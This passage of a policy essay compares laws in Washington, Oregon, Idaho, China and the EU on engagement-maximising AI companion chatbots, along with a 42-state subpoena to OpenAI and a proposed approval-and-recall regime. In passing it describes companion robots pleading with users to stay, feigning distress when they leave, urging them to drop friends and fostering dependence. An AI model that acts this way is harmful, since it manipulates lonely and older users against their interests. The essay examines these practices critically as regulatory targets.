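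Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) comes closer to banning engagement as a goal. For minors, operators must take reasonable measures to prevent rewards or affirmations that have "the purpose of reinforcing behavior or maximizing the time" a user engages. A company could reply that its purpose was to deepen trust, and a court would have to examine what went into the trust score. People who suffer a loss or injury from a violation can sue for the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

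Oregon's exemptions are a bigger problem for older users. They cover software used solely to support resident care in a facility, as well as stand-alone devices that act as voice-activated assistants. The second exemption lacks Washington's condition about relationships, so ElliQ's maker could argue that its robot falls outside the law. Both states' laws take effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

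The Idaho Legislature's *Conversational AI Safety Act* (2026), which takes effect in July 2027, is narrower. It bars operators from giving minors points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals to increase engagement, which does not appear to cover a robot saying it missed someone. California's earlier law has even less on this subject. According to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026), it lacks the stronger bans on manipulative engagement.

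A Virginia bill, SB 796, would have imposed a duty of loyalty that *From Bans to Recalls* (Bernstein, 2026) describes as barring platforms from putting engagement or retention metrics ahead of users' wellbeing. A connection score made up largely of frequency and consistency would probably count as such a metric whatever its name, but someone would still have to show that it harmed wellbeing. Legislators sent the bill for study instead of passing it. JCOTS now recommends reintroducing chatbot legislation that protects all users from extreme harms and requires transparency, though it acknowledges that there is little causal evidence linking particular design features to harm.

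### China's rules cover adults

China's Interim Measures for AI human-like interaction services took effect on July 15, 2026, and apply to services that offer the public continuing emotional interaction. The measures encourage using the technology for companionship for older people, according to City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation of the full text. Under Article 10, providers may not make it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users psychologically or induce dependence.

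This rule comes closer than any other now in force to addressing the problem with connection metrics, because it concerns what the company is trying to achieve. It would still be hard to apply, since companies are unlikely to write "induce dependence" in their plans, and a target for trust sounds like the opposite. An inspector would have to argue that the company knew its score rose with dependence and pursued a higher score anyway.

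Other articles are easier to enforce. When a user asks to leave, by voice or otherwise, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep them there. A provider also needs separate consent to train its models on sensitive personal information from conversations. The consent requirement could restrict training on a connection score more effectively than Article 10, because a depth score would reward the most personal disclosures.

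For older users, providers must give guidance on healthy use, display risks prominently, and respond promptly to questions and requests for help. All users get a reminder after every two hours of continuous use, but people who use a robot in many short exchanges, as New York's ElliQ users do, would hardly ever get one. A provider that notices signs of excessive dependence must also remind the user that the content comes from AI. That reminder may do little for someone who already knows this and has nobody else to talk to.

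Large providers must submit safety assessments that cover hours of use, users' ages and protections for older people. The assessments don't have to cover loneliness or contact with others, so regulators will get much the same usage data that agencies already see. The fines are also small. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the maximum at about $30,000, for violations that harm someone's life or health. The power to suspend a service is a much greater threat to a company.

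| Law | Whom its engagement rules protect | Would it catch a connection score built from usage? |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | Minors | No, but it bans several ways of raising one |
| Oregon | Minors | Only if the company used it to design rewards or affirmations |
| Idaho | Minors | No |
| China | Everyone | Only if regulators showed that dependence or replacing social contact was the goal |

The European Union's planned Digital Fairness Act could go further, because it concerns consumers of all ages. The European Commission's 2025 consultation on it covered addictive design, manipulative interfaces and unfair personalization. A rule against optimizing for use at consumers' expense might cover a robot that starts 30 conversations a day, but a ban on specific features, such as endless scrolling, would not. The EU's AI Act already prohibits systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age,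 but only if they distort people's behavior in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A few unnecessary conversations a day probably wouldn't meet that test.

### The subpoena to OpenAI

Existing consumer law may reveal more about metrics than the new statutes. On June 12, 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 state attorneys general. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that the subpoena demands records on user engagement and retention, advertising, sycophancy, health data, and the treatment of minors and seniors. OpenAI said it would engage constructively. The subpoena doesn't show that the company broke the law.

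Those documents could show whether OpenAI used return visits to choose between versions of ChatGPT after it said it didn't optimize for time spent, and whether anyone checked the effect on older users. Outsiders learned how Facebook used its connection score only because an employee leaked the records.

State laws against deceptive practices also give anti-engagement pledges some force, because a company can get into legal trouble for making false factual claims about its product. Unfortunately, this gives companies a reason to be vague. "We care about human flourishing" is much harder to disprove than "we do not optimize for time spent", so companies may respond to the investigation by promising less.

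### Approval and recall

Bernstein, a legal scholar writing for the Brookings Institution, wants regulators to treat companion chatbots more like drugs and medical devices. Before launch, a company would have to show that its product has working safeguards, doesn't foster excessive use and doesn't displace human relationships. After launch, it would report problems and changes in use, such as the hours people spend with the chatbot, and an agency could order a recall. The company could often comply with a software update, as carmakers do, and put the product back on the market once it was safe.

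Her main argument is that if one company makes its chatbot less addictive, it loses users to rivals that don't, so only a rule that binds all of them can change the outcome. This is persuasive for apps that compete for the same users. It applies less to a robot that a public agency chooses, since the agency could set such a rule itself.

Bernstein excludes elderly care from her proposal. Recalling robots used in elderly care would require special caution, given how some older people in Japan reacted to losing theirs. An update that stops a robot from pleading with people to stay would be far gentler than removing the robot.

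She argues that reporting wouldn't be a burden because companies already collect the data. They do record hours of use, but they can't tell from their logs whether someone's daughter has stopped visiting. To prove that a product doesn't displace relationships, they would need something like the six-month trial, and a small company might struggle to pay for one before it had sold anything. An agency could offer provisional approval for a few hundred homes and make wider sales depend on the results.

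### Privacy and paternalism

Better measures could also mean more surveillance. ElliQ already offers care teams real-time reports on members' wellbeing, drawn from check-ins about mood, sleep and pain. When the customer is a health plan, this puts a lonely person's conversations to use for their insurer. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that an earlier draft of China's rules called for providers to assess users' emotions and dependence while protecting their privacy, which is difficult because the assessment requires close monitoring.

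Measuring outcomes can be less intrusive than a usage dashboard, which covers everyone, every day. A trial needs information about human contact from around 400 people who have agreed to give it. Agencies should let people refuse the reports and still keep the robot, except for any data its safety functions need.

Paternalism is the harder objection. IAPP's *A View from DC* says the new laws in many ways "seek to regulate loneliness". The Nexus of Privacy's *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments* argues that Washington's list should protect all users, since many adults are vulnerable too. Part of the list would also suit adults, because few would miss a chatbot that feigns distress when they leave or encourages them to drop their friends. But the ban on romantic bonds would take away relationships that some Replika users chose, and the ban on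 prompting people to return for companionship would stop a robot from asking a housebound widow whether she'd like to talk.

The Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) criticizes the bill as vague and calls for testable requirements tied to concrete product features. A disclosure rule could meet that standard. Oregon already makes operators publish a yearly count of crisis referrals. It could also make them list the metrics they use to choose between versions, set staff targets or train models, and state whether any of these metrics include frequency or length of use. Companies would then have to disclose what goes into a connection score, and auditors could check the disclosure against company records.

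Such a rule restricts the company, not the user. The 88-year-old could keep talking to her robot for five hours a day, but its maker could no longer describe those hours to the agency as trust without saying how it had measured trust.
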